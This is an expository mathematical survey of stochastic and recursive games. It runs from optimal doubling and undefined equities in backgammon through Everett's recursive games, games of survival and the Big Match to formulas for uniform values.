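Backgammon is a two-player race in which dice determine how far the pieces can move. When people play for money, a player can offer to double the stake before rolling. The opponent must either give up and pay the current stake or play on at twice the stake. An opponent who accepts gains the sole right to double next. Players track the stake with a large die called the doubling cube, but doubling can continue past its highest face, 64.

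Keeler and Spencer (1975), in *Optimal Doubling in Backgammon*, worked out when to double in a simplified game where a player's chance of winning changes without jumps. If that chance is x, it reaches x + b before x − a with probability a/(a + b).

Keeler and Spencer prove that a player should double when their chance of winning reaches α, the same point at which the opponent should start giving up. If the opponent would give up, doubling wins the whole stake at once, so there is no reason to wait. If the opponent would still accept a little later, doubling now instead of then only adds to the loss in games that turn around in between.

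At α, the opponent must therefore be indifferent between paying the stake K and playing on at 2K. If he plays on, the first player's chance of winning either rises to 1 or falls to 1 − α. In the second case the opponent redoubles, and the first player does equally well by giving up. The two cases have probabilities (2α − 1)/α and (1 − α)/α, so

−K = 2K [(1 − α)/α − (2α − 1)/α].

The stake K cancels, leaving α = 4/5. Whatever the stake, a player should double with an 80% chance of winning and accept a double with at least a 20% chance.

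At these thresholds, an accepted double leads to another one with probability 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. The stake doubles each time, so the growth factor from one double to the next is 1/2, as in the doubling version of the 3-0-0-1 game. A cap on the number of doubles hardly changes the right doubling point, which is 75% with one double left, 81.25% with two, and 79.7% with three.

*Optimal Doubling Thresholds in Backgammon-like Stochastic Games* (Ju, Leifer and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to other multipliers and other limits on the number of offers. If we repeat the derivation above with a stake that triples, the threshold falls to 75%. An accepted offer then leads to another with probability 1/3, so m = 1. The threshold is still correct because either player can stop the stake from growing by giving up.

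In real backgammon, a player's chance of winning can jump, especially near the end. If the next roll will decide the game, a player should double with any chance of winning above 50%, and the opponent should accept with a chance of at least 25%. For a simplified version of the final race, Keeler and Spencer calculated that players should redouble when their chance of winning reaches between 69% and 74%, depending on how far they have left to go.

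### Positions that may have no value

The thresholds also determine whether the average result exists. If both players double whenever their chance of winning reaches d, and both always accept, the growth factor is 2(1 − d)/d, which is below 1 only if d is above 2/3. Keeler and Spencer point out that many experts recommended doubling at about 65%, which gives a factor of 1.08. Each player's average winnings and average losses are then both infinite, so their difference is undefined. In the smooth model, this problem comes only from the strategies, since either player can switch to the 80% rule and limit the growth by giving up when the odds are poor.

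Floyd (1982), in *Riding the Tiger*, analyzed a real position in which the better strategy is much harder to identify. Each player needs a particular roll, with probability 11/36, to bring a piece back into play. Floyd assumes that whoever gets it first wins twice the stake. If both players redouble at every turn, the stake doubles with each miss, so the growth factor is 2 × 25/36, or about 1.39. Let E be the position's worth to the player about to roll, as a multiple of the stake before doubling. After a miss the opponent is in the same position, which gives

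E = 2 × (11/36 × 2 − 25/36 × E).

The solution, 0.51, is wrong. The actual average would be the sum 1.22 − 1.70 + 2.36 − 3.27 + …, which does not converge because its terms keep growing.

A different starting guess reveals the error. If nobody redoubles, the position is worth 0.36 to the player about to roll. Putting 0.36 into the equation, and then putting each result back in, gives 0.72, 0.22, 0.92, −0.05, 1.30 and −0.58, which move further and further from 0.51. These are the true values of the position if the players stop after one redouble, two redoubles and so on. In each case, the player who makes the last redouble has the advantage.

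In *Undefined Equity*, Zare (2004) suggests another test, changing a payoff to see whether the answer moves in the right direction. A 10% increase in the opponent's prize for rolling the number first should make the position worse for the player about to roll, but the equation's solution rises from about 0.5 to about 0.7.

A cap on the stake gives the position a definite value, but that value does not converge as the cap rises. Zare finds that, with the cube at 2, the player about to roll should redouble if the cap is 64 or 256, but not if it is 128 or 512. In the smooth model, by contrast, the capped thresholds quickly approach 80%.

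A position may have a value even if the average is undefined for one pair of strategies, because better strategies might exist. But in Zare's calculations, a player who always redoubles beats anyone who plans to stop after a fixed number of redoubles, and when both players always redouble, the average is undefined. Chow (2026), in *Are there undefined equities in backgammon?*, concludes that some positions very likely have no value when the stake is unlimited, but that the argument falls slightly short of a rigorous proof.

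### Limited wealth and attitudes to risk

No player can cover an unlimited stake. Once wealth limits the stake, the available choices depend on s, and V(s) = s V(1) no longer holds. Suppose the column player cannot cover a stake above 8 in the game worth 1.82, where the stake always doubles after Bottom and Right. Play then ends after any round at a stake of 8.

| Stake | Doublings left | Value per unit of stake | Probability of Top |
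|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.364 | 0.455 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.662 | 0.554 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.771 | 0.590 |
| Any, with no limit | Unlimited | 1.823 | 0.608 |

The row player now needs a different mixture at each stake. One can still solve the game by working back from the highest stake, as one would from a known last round. The simple scaled solution is a good approximation when the stake is far below the limit.

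Taking the growing stake out of the calculation is never a good approximation in Floyd's position, because the right play depends on who can afford the last redouble. A player who redoubles three times and then stops loses 0.58 of the original stake on average, when he would have won 0.36 on average by not redoubling. High stakes are also fairly likely. There is a 5.4% chance that each player misses four times, which takes the cube to 1,024.

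The scaling also fails in tournament play, because players want to be first to reach a set number of points. According to *On Doubling in Tournament Backgammon*, a player whose opponent needs only one more point should double as soon as the rules allow. Losing the game would lose the match at any stake, so the player risks nothing extra by raising it. Zare notes in *Backgammon Ends* that every position has a value both in match play and when the cube has a cap.

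A player's attitude to risk can make the stake matter even when she can afford it. Suppose a gambler has 100 coins and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, so each extra coin matters less the more she has. She should accept a 60% chance of winning 10 coins against a 40% chance of losing 10, but refuse to bet 50 at the same odds. If she had 200 coins, she should likewise accept a bet of 20 and refuse a bet of 100. It may therefore be possible to replace the stake in the state with the ratio of stake to wealth.

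A simpler form of scaling is still possible if a player's utility from each round is a power of that round's payoff and the player adds these utilities over time. If the power is θ, multiplying the payoff by G multiplies the utility by G^θ, so the growth factor becomes βcG^θ. Stachurski and Zhang use a condition of this kind for a single decision maker. If payoffs double every round and the discount factor is 0.6, the growth factor is 1.2 when utility is proportional to money and 0.85 when utility is the square root of money. A two-player game with such utilities is generally no longer zero-sum.

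## Solving games that pay only when they end

Everett's recursive games pay nothing until they end. Here is a small example with one state, in which endless play pays 0.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | game repeats | 1, game ends |
| Bottom | 1, game ends | 0, game ends |

In a dissertation on computer-game opponents, Keffer presents a similar game as a practice fight between two sisters. The row player hides with a dagger while her sister holds a bow and a single arrow. The row player can stay hidden (Top) or run out (Bottom), and her sister can wait (Left) or shoot (Right). The row player wins if she stays hidden while her sister wastes the arrow, or if she runs out while her sister waits. She loses if she runs out as her sister shoots. If she stays hidden and her sister waits, nothing changes.

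Let v be the value of the game, so that the one-shot table has v in its Top-Left cell. If v is below 1, the table has no saddle point, and the row player picks Top with probability 1/(2 − v), which is also the amount she secures. Then v = 1/(2 − v), or (v − 1)² = 0, which holds only when v = 1, so v cannot be below 1. The column player can hold her to 1 by always picking Right, so v cannot be above 1 either, and the value is 1.

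With v = 1, the one-shot table has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the row player's only optimal strategy is to pick Top every time. In the whole game, this earns her nothing against an opponent who always picks Left, because the game never ends. Unlike the false solutions of the last section, where a growing stake led to the wrong value, this solution has the right value but the wrong strategy.

The row player can get close to the value of the game by picking Bottom with a small probability ε in every round. If her opponent always picks Left, she eventually wins. If he ever picks Right, the game ends in that round and she wins with probability 1 − ε. She can therefore guarantee 1 − ε, but no strategy guarantees exactly 1. If she never picks Bottom, he can pick Left forever and she never wins. Otherwise, he can pick Left until the first round in which she might pick Bottom, then pick Right, so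 she has some chance of losing.

If play must stop after n rounds, with a payoff of 0 if nobody has ended it, the game is worth n/(n + 1). That is 1/2 with one round, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three. It takes 99 rounds to come within 0.01 of the endless game's value of 1. By then the estimate is changing by only about 0.0001 per round, so a small change between rounds doesn't mean that the error is small. The strategies from the limited game are still useful in the endless one. With n rounds left, the row player picks Top with probability n/(n + 1), and if she uses that same probability in every round of the endless game, she secures n/(n + 1).

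### Why Shapley's proof fails

Shapley's proof assumes that the game has some chance of stopping after every pair of choices, but in the example it has no chance of stopping after Top and Left. Solving the one-shot games never moves two lists of guesses further apart, but it may not bring them closer together, so there can be many fixed points. In the earlier game where a single player collects 1 coin or waits, the equation is v = max(1, v), and every number of at least 1 solves it.

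The last step of the proof also fails, for the same reason as in the waiting game. If the players always pick Top and Left, the game is certain to still be running after any number of rounds, so a promised payment never loses value.

In a game with one state, the fixed points form an interval. By Milnor and Shapley's rule, the value is the fixed point closest to the payoff for endless play. In the waiting game, endless play pays 0, so the value is 1. If endless play paid 2, the value would be 2 and the player should wait. When the endless payoff is not 0, one can subtract it from every final payoff, solve the game with endless play paying 0, and add it back.

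### Everett's test for the value

With several states, the test uses lists of numbers, or vectors, with one number for each state in which play can continue. For any list u, let T(u) be the list of one-shot values with u as the continuation values. Final payoffs stay as they are. Li and Sorin (2018), in *Uniform Value for Recursive Games with Compact Actions*, define two sets of lists. A list u belongs to the row player's set if

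- T(u)(k) ≥ u(k) in every state k, and
- T(u)(k) > u(k) in every state where u(k) > 0.

It belongs to the column player's set if

- T(u)(k) ≤ u(k) in every state k, and
- T(u)(k) < u(k) in every state where u(k) < 0.

Everett proved that, when there are finitely many states, there is exactly one list to which both sets come arbitrarily close, and that this list gives the value from each state. For every ε > 0, each player also has a stationary strategy that comes within ε of these values.

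In the opening example, u is a single number. If u is at most 1, then T(u) = 1/(2 − u), and

T(u) − u = (1 − u)²/(2 − u).

This is positive for every u below 1, so they are all in the row player's set. The number 1 is not in that set, because it is positive and T(1) only equals 1. For u above 1, T(u) stays at 1, which is less than u. The column player's set consists of 1 and everything above it. The two sets meet at 1, which is the value.

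The row player's set contains numbers arbitrarily close to 1 but not 1 itself, and she cannot secure exactly 1. But a player can sometimes have an optimal strategy even when her set leaves out its upper endpoint. In the waiting game, the player's set also leaves out 1, yet she can secure 1 by collecting the coin at once.

### Why a player can secure any list in the set

Suppose u is in the row player's set, and in every round she uses an optimal mixture from the one-shot game built on u. Let her balance be u(k) while play is in state k, and the final payoff once the game ends. The first condition keeps her average balance from falling, whatever her opponent does.

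When the balance is positive, the second condition makes it rise on average, and because there are finitely many states, the average rise is at least some fixed positive amount. The balance also has an upper limit, so the average number of rounds played in states with a positive balance is limited. The chance that play is still in one of these states after n rounds therefore tends to zero as n grows. If play continues forever in the other states, the balance is zero or negative, so the true payoff of 0 is at least as high. Her average payoff from starting state k is therefore at least u(k).

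In the example with u = 0.99, the row player picks Bottom with probability 1/101, and the average balance rises by about 0.000099 per round. The average balance can rise only from 0.99 to 1, so play lasts at most 101 rounds on average. With u = 1, she always picks Top, and the balance can stay at 1 forever while she receives nothing.

The same argument with the signs reversed shows that the column player can hold her to any list in his own set.

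### From one state to several

The harder half of the theorem is that the two sets always meet. According to Li and Sorin, Everett proved this by induction on the number of states. A two-state game shows the idea.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| State A, Top | go to state B | 1, game ends |
| State A, Bottom | 1, game ends | 0, game ends |
| State B, Top | go to state A | 0, game ends |
| State B, Bottom | 0, game ends | 1, game ends |

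We first treat state B as an ending that pays z. This leaves a game with one state, A, which is worth 1/(2 − z). Putting that value into B's table and applying the formula ab/(a + b) makes B worth 1/(3 − z). This value must equal z, so z = 1/(3 − z). The solution is z = (3 − √5)/2, so B is worth about 0.382 and A about 0.618.

In general, one treats the last state as an ending that pays z, solves the smaller game, and uses the result to calculate the last state's one-shot value, f(z). Raising z by some amount raises f(z) by no more than that amount. The solutions of f(z) = z therefore form an interval, as in a game with one state, and the last state's true value is again the solution closest to 0.

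Suppose this solution is positive. For every smaller z, f(z) is greater than z, which gives the row player the strict inequality she needs. The column player can play almost optimally between visits to the last state, allowing himself an error of ε/2 after the first visit, ε/4 after the second and so on. These errors add up to less than ε, and if the visits never stop, he pays nothing, so endless play does not hurt him. Milnor and Shapley use shrinking errors in the same way in one of their proofs. The column player's strategy depends on the number of visits, so finding a stationary one takes a further argument.

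### Finding the strategies by discounting

In 1992, the game theorists Thuijsman and Vrieze took another route, through discounted games. If a payoff loses a small fraction λ of its worth in each round, waiting for ever is no longer as good as winning soon. The equation becomes

v(k) = (1 − λ) × one-shot value in state k,

as Solan and Vieille (2000), in *Uniform Value in Recursive Games*, write it. Shapley's proof applies again, so the equation has one solution and both players have optimal stationary strategies.

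In the opening example, the discounted value v satisfies v = (1 − λ)/(2 − v), so v = 1 − √λ. The row player picks Top with probability 1/(1 + √λ), so she always has some chance of picking Bottom. When λ = 0.01, the discounted value is 0.9, and her strategy guarantees her about 0.909 in the original game. When λ = 0.0001, it guarantees her about 0.990.

If no final payoff is negative, this gives a short proof that the game has a value. A strategy that secures some amount in the discounted game secures at least as much without discounting. The discounted values rise towards a limit as λ falls, so the row player can secure an amount as close to this limit as she likes. The limit is also a fixed point of the undiscounted one-shot games. The column player can keep the average balance from rising by using his optimal mixtures from those games. If play never ends, he pays 0, which is no more than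 the limit.

The column player has to know the limit to do this. Keffer points out that Thuijsman and Vrieze's construction has this drawback for the losing player in general. Keffer instead subtracts a small fixed amount for every round, which gives both players strategies that don't require knowing the value in advance.

### Long games and games with infinitely many states

Suppose a game's final payoff repeats in every round after the game ends, and the players care about their average payoff over a fixed number of rounds. A game has a uniform value if, for every ε > 0, each player has a single strategy that guarantees that value to within ε in every sufficiently long game. The players then need not know exactly how long the game will last.

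Li and Sorin prove that every recursive game with finitely many states has a uniform value, and that stationary strategies are enough. If u is in the row player's set, then (1 − λ)T(u) ≥ u for every sufficiently small λ, so the same list and mixtures work for all these discount rates. The strategies depend only on the state, so players can use them without seeing their opponent's choices. When a game also pays during play, near-optimal strategies may need to depend on the whole history, as in the Big Match, which the next section covers.

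With infinitely many states, a uniform value may not exist. In *Recursive games*, Li and Venel (2015) give an example with one player, who can wait as long as she likes and then jump. With probability 1/2, she gets 1 in every round from then on. Otherwise, she gets 0 for as many rounds as she waited, and then loses 2 in every round after that.

If the game lasts 1,000 rounds, she should jump after 500. The losses then come too late to count, and she averages about 1/4 per round. With discounting, her average is w/2 − w², where w is the weight on the future when she jumps, and this is at most 1/16. (Li and Venel give 1/8, which would be correct for a loss of 1.) In the endless game, jumping leads to a long-run average of −1/2, so she should never jump and the game is worth 0. The best time to jump depends on how long the game lasts, and no single strategy is nearly optimal for all long games.

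Li and Venel prove that a uniform value exists if, for every ε, there are finitely many game lengths such that the values for any other length are within ε of the values for one of them in every state. Solan and Vieille prove that a game with countably many states and finitely many choices also has a uniform value if, for some positive number, only finitely many states have a value at or below it. Both results assume bounded final payoffs, so they do not cover games where the prize can keep doubling forever.

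### Games of survival

In Milnor and Shapley's games of survival, the state is a player's wealth. Two gamblers have *R* coins between them and play the same table of money payments repeatedly until one goes broke. The row player scores 1 if she ruins her opponent, 0 if she goes broke, and *Q*, a number from 0 to 1, if both survive forever. Since coins matter only for survival, if she has *r* coins and would win *a* coins in some cell, that cell of the one-shot table contains the value of having *r* + *a* coins.

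If all payments are whole numbers, the game has finitely many states, and Everett's theorem applies when Q is constant. Milnor and Shapley also allow payments such as 1 and √2, which can lead to infinitely many different fortunes.

Locally optimal strategies, which are optimal in every round's one-shot game, can fail here just as they do in the waiting game. Suppose the row player chooses whether to win or lose a coin each round, and her opponent has no choice. She can always ruin him, so every fortune is worth 1. Milnor and Shapley consider the strategy of losing a coin whenever she has more than 1 and winning one otherwise. If she has 2 of the 4 coins, losing one is locally optimal because a fortune of 1 coin is also worth 1. But she then moves between 1 and 2 coins forever and scores only Q.

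The opposite can also happen. Milnor and Shapley describe an optimal strategy for a game with three choices each, in which the opponent's third choice is a mistake. The player normally chooses between her first two options with equal probability, but in the round after he makes the mistake, she chooses among all three with equal probability. The following table of coin payments gives such a game.

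| | Left | Right | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Middle | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom | −1 | −1 | 1 |

With r coins out of R, the value is r/R. Suppose she has 1 coin out of 4, which gives her a 1/4 chance of winning. If her opponent makes the mistake, she has 2 coins, which should be worth 1/2. If she then mixes all three choices equally and he picks Left, she goes up to 3 coins a third of the time and down to 1 coin otherwise, which is worth 5/12 on average. Her play was therefore not locally optimal, but she loses only part of what she gained from his mistake. She also has at least a one-in-three chance of winning a coin in every round, so the game is sure to end. Optimal play requires only that she secure 1/4 from the start, and this strategy does.

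Milnor and Shapley prove that if no payment in the table is 0, the value does not depend on Q. Both players then have strategies that are locally optimal and sure to end the game. These strategies use the same probabilities at all fortunes with the same value, and a player who uses one gains from every mistake the opponent makes. In the game where the row player chooses whether to win or lose a coin, such a strategy would require her to make the same choice with 1 coin as with 2. Losing her only coin would ruin her, so she always chooses to win.

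When a payment can be 0, the payoff for double survival may matter. In another of their examples, the rows are (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0), so the row player can refuse to bet by choosing the third row. If the players have 4 coins between them, the values are as follows.

| Payoff if both survive (Q) | She has 1 coin | She has 2 coins | She has 3 coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
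| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose Q is 1/2 and she has 2 coins. She should bet until she has either 4 coins or 1, and with 1 coin she should refuse to bet from then on. She reaches 4 coins first with probability 1/3, so she averages 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Refusing at every fortune is also locally optimal, since each refusal leaves her in a state with the same value, but it earns her only 1/2.

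The size of the stake relative to the players' wealth can matter much more than Q. Suppose her opponent hides a ball under one of three cups, and she wins a coin if she guesses the cup and loses one otherwise. Both should choose at random, so she wins a third of the time. If she starts with r of the R coins, her chance of ruining him is (2^r − 1)/(2^R − 1). With 2 coins out of 4 this is 1/5, with 4 out of 8 it is 1/17, and with 8 out of 16 it is 1/257. She starts with half the money in each case, but the game tends to last more rounds when the stake is a smaller share of that money, so her disadvantage in each round is more likely to decide the outcome.

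For general tables without zeros, Milnor and Shapley find a number c such that replacing each entry a with (e^(ca) − 1)/c gives a table with value 0. If neither player has a single choice that rules out losing money, the chance of survival is approximately (e^(cr) − 1)/(e^(cR) − 1). In the cup game, e^c is 2 and the formula is exact. As stakes shrink relative to wealth, the chance approaches 0 if the money table has a negative value, 1 if it has a positive value, and r/R if its value is 0.

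### How slow value iteration can be

In one of Milnor and Shapley's examples, a player can bring her probability of winning as close to 1 as she likes by making her three choices with probabilities 1 − ε, ε − ε² and ε². The same probabilities work in a larger version of the opening example.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | game repeats | game repeats | 1, game ends |
| Middle | game repeats | 1, game ends | 0, game ends |
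| Bottom | 1, game ends | 0, game ends | 0, game ends |

If the column player picks Middle, for example, the row player's middle choice wins and her bottom choice loses. She picks the winning choice so much more often than the losing one that, once the game ends, she has won with probability 1 − ε. She does at least as well against his other choices, so the game is worth 1. But with ε = 0.01, she picks Bottom only once in 10,000 rounds, and the game can last that long if he keeps picking Left.

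Value iteration from 0 is correspondingly slow. Let x be 1 divided by the current error. Each repetition increases x by 1 in the two-choice game, but by only 1/(1 + x) with three choices and 1/(1 + x + x²) with four. Games with more choices follow the same pattern.

| Choices per player | Repetitions to come within 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99 |
| 3 | about 5,100 |
| 4 | about 338,000 |
| 5 | about 25 million |

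Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen (2010), in *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration*, prove that the worst case is far slower still when there are several states. In their games, one player tries to reach a goal and the other tries to keep her from it for ever, so the final payoffs are 1 and 0. With N states in which play can continue and m choices per player, even a rough approximation can take

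2^(m^Θ(N))

repetitions, where Θ(N) stands for a number that grows in proportion to N. If it were exactly N, a game with two choices and five states could take 2³², or about 4 billion, repetitions, and a sixth state would raise this to 2⁶⁴. The same bounds hold for strategy iteration, which repeatedly improves a stationary strategy instead of a list of values. Even with a single state, Hansen and colleagues find that the worst case grows exponentially.

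### Which numbers can be values

Solving the equation directly is often quicker for small games, though the answer may be irrational, as it was in Raghavan's discounted game. *Values of Absorbing Recursive Games Express All Real Algebraic Numbers* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) discusses a family of examples that includes this one.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 with probability 1/2, otherwise game repeats | 1, game ends |
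| Bottom | 1, game ends | 2, game ends |

The top-left entry of the one-shot game is 1 + v/2. Equalising the expected payoffs of each player's choices gives v = (1 + v)/(1 + v/2), which simplifies to v² = 2, so the value of the game is √2. Each player uses their first choice with probability 0.586.

An algebraic number is a solution of a polynomial equation with rational coefficients, and its degree is the lowest degree of any such equation. Asadi and Chatterjee prove that every real algebraic number of degree m is the value of a recursive game with one continuing state, m choices per player, and only rational payoffs and probabilities. This settles a conjecture that Oliu-Barton and Vigeral made in 2023. Oliu-Barton had already shown that the value of such a game cannot have degree above m, so a number such as π, which solves no such equation, cannot be the value.

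In the games Asadi and Chatterjee construct, each cell ends the game with some positive probability q and payoff w. If z is the continuation value, the cell's one-shot entry is qw + (1 − q)z = z + q(w − z). So z is the value of the game exactly when the table with entries q(w − z) has value 0. For any algebraic number z, they find rational values of q and w, and a mixture for each player, that make every row and column of this table average exactly 0. Every cell can end the game, so Shapley's condition holds and both players have exactly optimal strategies.

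When each player has five or more choices, there may be no exact formula for the value using only arithmetic and roots. For example, a one-state game with five choices for each player can have as its value the real solution of z⁵ − z − 1 = 0, which is about 1.167 and has no such formula.

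## Endless games that pay in every round

When a game pays in every round and never stops, players can compare average payoffs per round. This makes sense only if the stake stays bounded. If the stake doubled every round, the latest round would outweigh all the earlier ones combined.

### Why the one-shot equation is not enough

With n rounds left, the current round contributes only 1/n of the average. As n grows, current payoffs drop out of the one-shot game, which leaves the equation

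v(k) = val[ Σ q(k′ | k, i, j) v(k′) ].

The value of the game has to satisfy this equation, but other numbers may satisfy it too, as in Sorin's game mentioned earlier. The following table gives a version of that game.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.8, game repeats | 0 in this and every later round |
| Bottom | 1 in this and every later round | 0.3, game repeats |

For a guess v, the one-shot table has rows (v, 0) and (1, v). If v is from 0 to 1, the bottom right cell is a saddle point and the table is worth v, so every number in that range solves the equation. The game itself is worth 0.3, because the row player can guarantee at least that by always picking Bottom, and the column player can keep her from getting more by always picking Right.

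Sorin recovers the lost payoffs with a second game, in which each player may use only strategies that are optimal in the one-shot game and the payoff is the current payoff minus v. For v strictly between 0 and 1, this leaves only Bottom and Right, so the second game is worth 0.3 − v. This changes from positive to negative at v = 0.3, which is the true value. In 1974, Elon Kohlberg used the same idea to prove that a game has a value whenever play can leave only one of its states.

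### The Big Match

Gillette's Big Match, from 1957, is the best-known game of this kind. In each round the column player picks Left or Right, and the row player tries to predict his choice. She can predict Right as often as she likes, but the first time she predicts Left, the result of that round repeats forever.

| | He picks Left | He picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| She predicts Left | 1 in this and every later round | 0 in this and every later round |
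| She predicts Right | 0, game repeats | 1, game repeats |

He can hold her to an average of 1/2 by choosing between his two actions with equal probability in every round. If the number of rounds is fixed, she can guarantee an average of exactly 1/2. With n rounds left, the table of total payoffs has rows (n, 0) and ((n − 1)/2, (n + 1)/2). Its value is n/2, and she predicts Left with probability 1/(n + 1). In the discounted game, where λ is again 1 minus the discount factor, the value is also 1/2, and she predicts Left with probability λ/(1 + λ).

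If she always predicts Right in the endless game, he can pick Left forever and she gets nothing. Yet both probabilities shrink to 0 as the game gets longer or the players more patient, which suggests that in the endless game she should never predict Left. Predicting Right is also her only optimal choice in the undiscounted one-shot game with v = 1/2, whose rows are (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2).

Predicting Left with any fixed positive probability in each round is just as bad. He can always pick Right, and eventually she predicts Left and gets 0 from then on. So no stationary strategy guarantees her more than 0, whereas in Everett's recursive games stationary strategies can come within epsilon of the value.

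Letting the probability depend on the round number doesn't solve the problem either. If she is sure to predict Left eventually, he always picks Right. Otherwise, after some round the chance that she will ever predict Left is below ε. He picks Right up to that round and Left from then on, which holds her long-run average below ε.

So she has to respond to what he has done. If he could use only a stationary strategy, one observation would be enough. She could predict Right in the first round, then Left in the second if he had picked Left, and otherwise Right forever. If he picks Left with probability y, this earns her y² + (1 − y)² on average, which is at least 1/2. But an opponent who can change his behaviour can defeat this by picking Left once and then Right. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) points out that no strategy a finite automaton can carry out is close to optimal against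 an unrestricted opponent.

### A strategy that counts

In 1968, David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a strategy that works. In the version Renault presents, the row player starts a counter at some whole number M. Until she predicts Left, the counter goes up by 1 each time her opponent picks Right and down by 1 each time he picks Left. When the counter is at c, she predicts Left with probability 1/(c + 1)².

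If M is 9, she predicts Left with probability 1/100 in the first round. The probability rises to 1/25 if the counter falls to 4, and at 0 she always predicts Left. She has little reason to risk ending the game while her opponent often picks Right, because her payoffs are high. If he often picks Left, her payoffs are low, but a prediction of Left is more likely to succeed.

The probabilities come from one-shot games in which the counter c is part of the state. Let the continuation value at c be c/(2(c + 1)), which is a little below 1/2. When the counter is 9, this gives the following table.

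| | He picks Left | He picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| She predicts Left | 1 | 0 |
| She predicts Right | 8/18 ≈ 0.444 | 10/22 ≈ 0.455 |

The table has value 0.45, equal to the continuation value at 9, and she predicts Left with probability 1/100. The same calculation works for every positive c, so on average her continuation value never falls, whatever he does.

Her actual earnings keep up with these values. Before she predicts Left, she earns 1 whenever he picks Right. The counter can't go below 0, so his Lefts can outnumber his Rights by at most M, and after t such rounds she has at least (t − M)/2 coins. Renault shows that her average over T rounds is therefore at least

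M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T).

With M = 9, she is guaranteed at least 0.44 in any game of 450 rounds or more. She can bring the guarantee as close to 1/2 as she likes by choosing a larger M, but it then takes more rounds to apply. The value of the endless game is therefore 1/2.

The counter has no upper limit, so this strategy needs more and more memory. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025), in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, prove that if her opponent can see what she remembers, no strategy with a fixed, finite memory guarantees her more than 0. But every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many states and choices has near-optimal strategies whose number of memory states grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. These strategies update their memory partly at random.

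### Letting the discounting vanish

To find the value of an endless game, one can solve the discounted game for smaller and smaller λ. An entry in the one-shot table is then

λ × current payoff + (1 − λ) × expected continuation value,

and for each λ there is exactly one fixed point. In the example based on Sorin's game, it is 0.3 for every λ. In Renault's earlier game, where only top and left lead to another choice, it is 1/(1 + √λ), which approaches 1.

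Truman Bewley and Kohlberg proved in 1976 that the discounted values converge as λ shrinks to 0 if there are finitely many states and choices. For each λ, finitely many polynomial inequalities describe the optimal strategies and the values. A theorem of Tarski and Seidenberg lets us eliminate the strategies, leaving polynomial conditions on λ and the values alone. Near 0, a function that satisfies such conditions is a power series in λ or in some root of λ, such as √λ, so it can't oscillate forever as λ shrinks. Bewley and Kohlberg also proved that the average values of games with n rounds converge to the same limit as n grows.

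In some games the discounted strategies also have a limit. Vrieze, in *Stochastic Games and Stationary Strategies*, shows that this limit is optimal if, for every pair of stationary strategies, play eventually settles into the same set of states wherever it starts. The Big Match fails this condition because a prediction of Left can fix the payoff permanently at either 0 or 1. If the result of such a prediction instead lasted 100 rounds on average, after which the players started again, the predictor could secure exactly 1/2 by predicting Left with probability 1/101.

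Vrieze also proves that if both players have optimal stationary strategies, the discounted value differs from its limit by at most a constant multiple of λ. In Renault's game the difference is about √λ, which exceeds any constant multiple of λ when λ is small enough, so at least one player has no optimal stationary strategy. The converse is false, because in the Big Match the difference is always 0, yet no stationary strategy guarantees the row player more than the lowest payoff.

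### Adjusting the discount rate during play

A game whose values converge may still lack a uniform value, which players can approach without knowing how long the game will last. In 1981, Mertens and Neyman proved that every game with finitely many states and choices has a uniform value, and that it equals the limit of the discounted values. Mertens and Neyman (1982) state in *Stochastic games have a value* that the same near-optimal strategies also work in the endless game.

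Renault describes a version for payoffs between 0 and 1. The player keeps a running score and does the following in each round.

1. Play optimally in the one-shot game for the current discount rate λ.
2. Add to the score the payoff just received, minus the discounted value of the new state, plus 4ε. If this would take the score below its starting level, reset it to that level.
3. Choose the next λ from the score, with a higher score giving a smaller λ.

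A player who has done well becomes more patient, and one who has done badly gives more weight to current payoffs. The counting strategy for the Big Match works the same way. Its probability 1/(c + 1)² is the optimal probability in the discounted game with λ = 1/(c(c + 2)), so a lower counter means a higher discount rate.

The method works because λ changes slowly enough for the average value of the current state to stay within ε of where it started, and because the score limits how far payoffs can fall behind these values. Since the score never drops below its starting level, the player's total payoff over T rounds is at least the total of the state values, minus 4εT, minus the number of rounds in which the score is at its lowest. On average there are at most 1/(λ₁ε) such rounds, where λ₁ is the initial discount rate. This number doesn't depend on T, so its effect on the average payoff disappears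 in a long game. Renault calculates that the average payoff is within 8ε of the limit value, and the player can make ε as small as they like.

The player has to observe her payoffs to keep the score, which she need not do in a discounted game.

### A formula for the value

*A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2019) gives a way to calculate the value from a single table for each starting state. The rows and columns are the two players' pure stationary strategies, which specify one definite choice in every state. Each pair of strategies gives a discounted payoff of the form A/B, where A and B are determinants and B is positive. The cell for that pair contains A − zB, where z is a trial number.

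The value of this table falls as z rises and is 0 exactly when z is the discounted value. The table uses A − zB instead of A/B − z because, when players randomise in each state, A and B are averages of their values for pure strategies, but A/B generally is not.

To find the value of the endless game, we divide the table's value by λ^N, where N is the number of states, and let λ shrink to 0. The game's value is the z at which the result changes from positive to negative. The Big Match has three states, counting the two in which the payoff has become permanent. Its table, divided by λ², is as follows.

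| | He picks Left | He picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| She predicts Left | 1 − z | −z |
| She predicts Right | −λz | λ(1 − z) |

For z between 0 and 1, the value of this table is λ(1 − 2z)/(1 + λ). If we divide this by λ and let λ go to 0, we get 1 − 2z, which changes sign at z = 1/2.

One can therefore find the value by repeatedly halving an interval. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, one starts at z = 1/2, keeps the half that contains the change of sign, and repeats. Ten steps narrow the interval to length 1/1024. Oliu-Barton developed this method in *New algorithms for solving stochastic games* (2018) and calculated a positive λ small enough to give the correct sign at each step, which avoids computing a limit.

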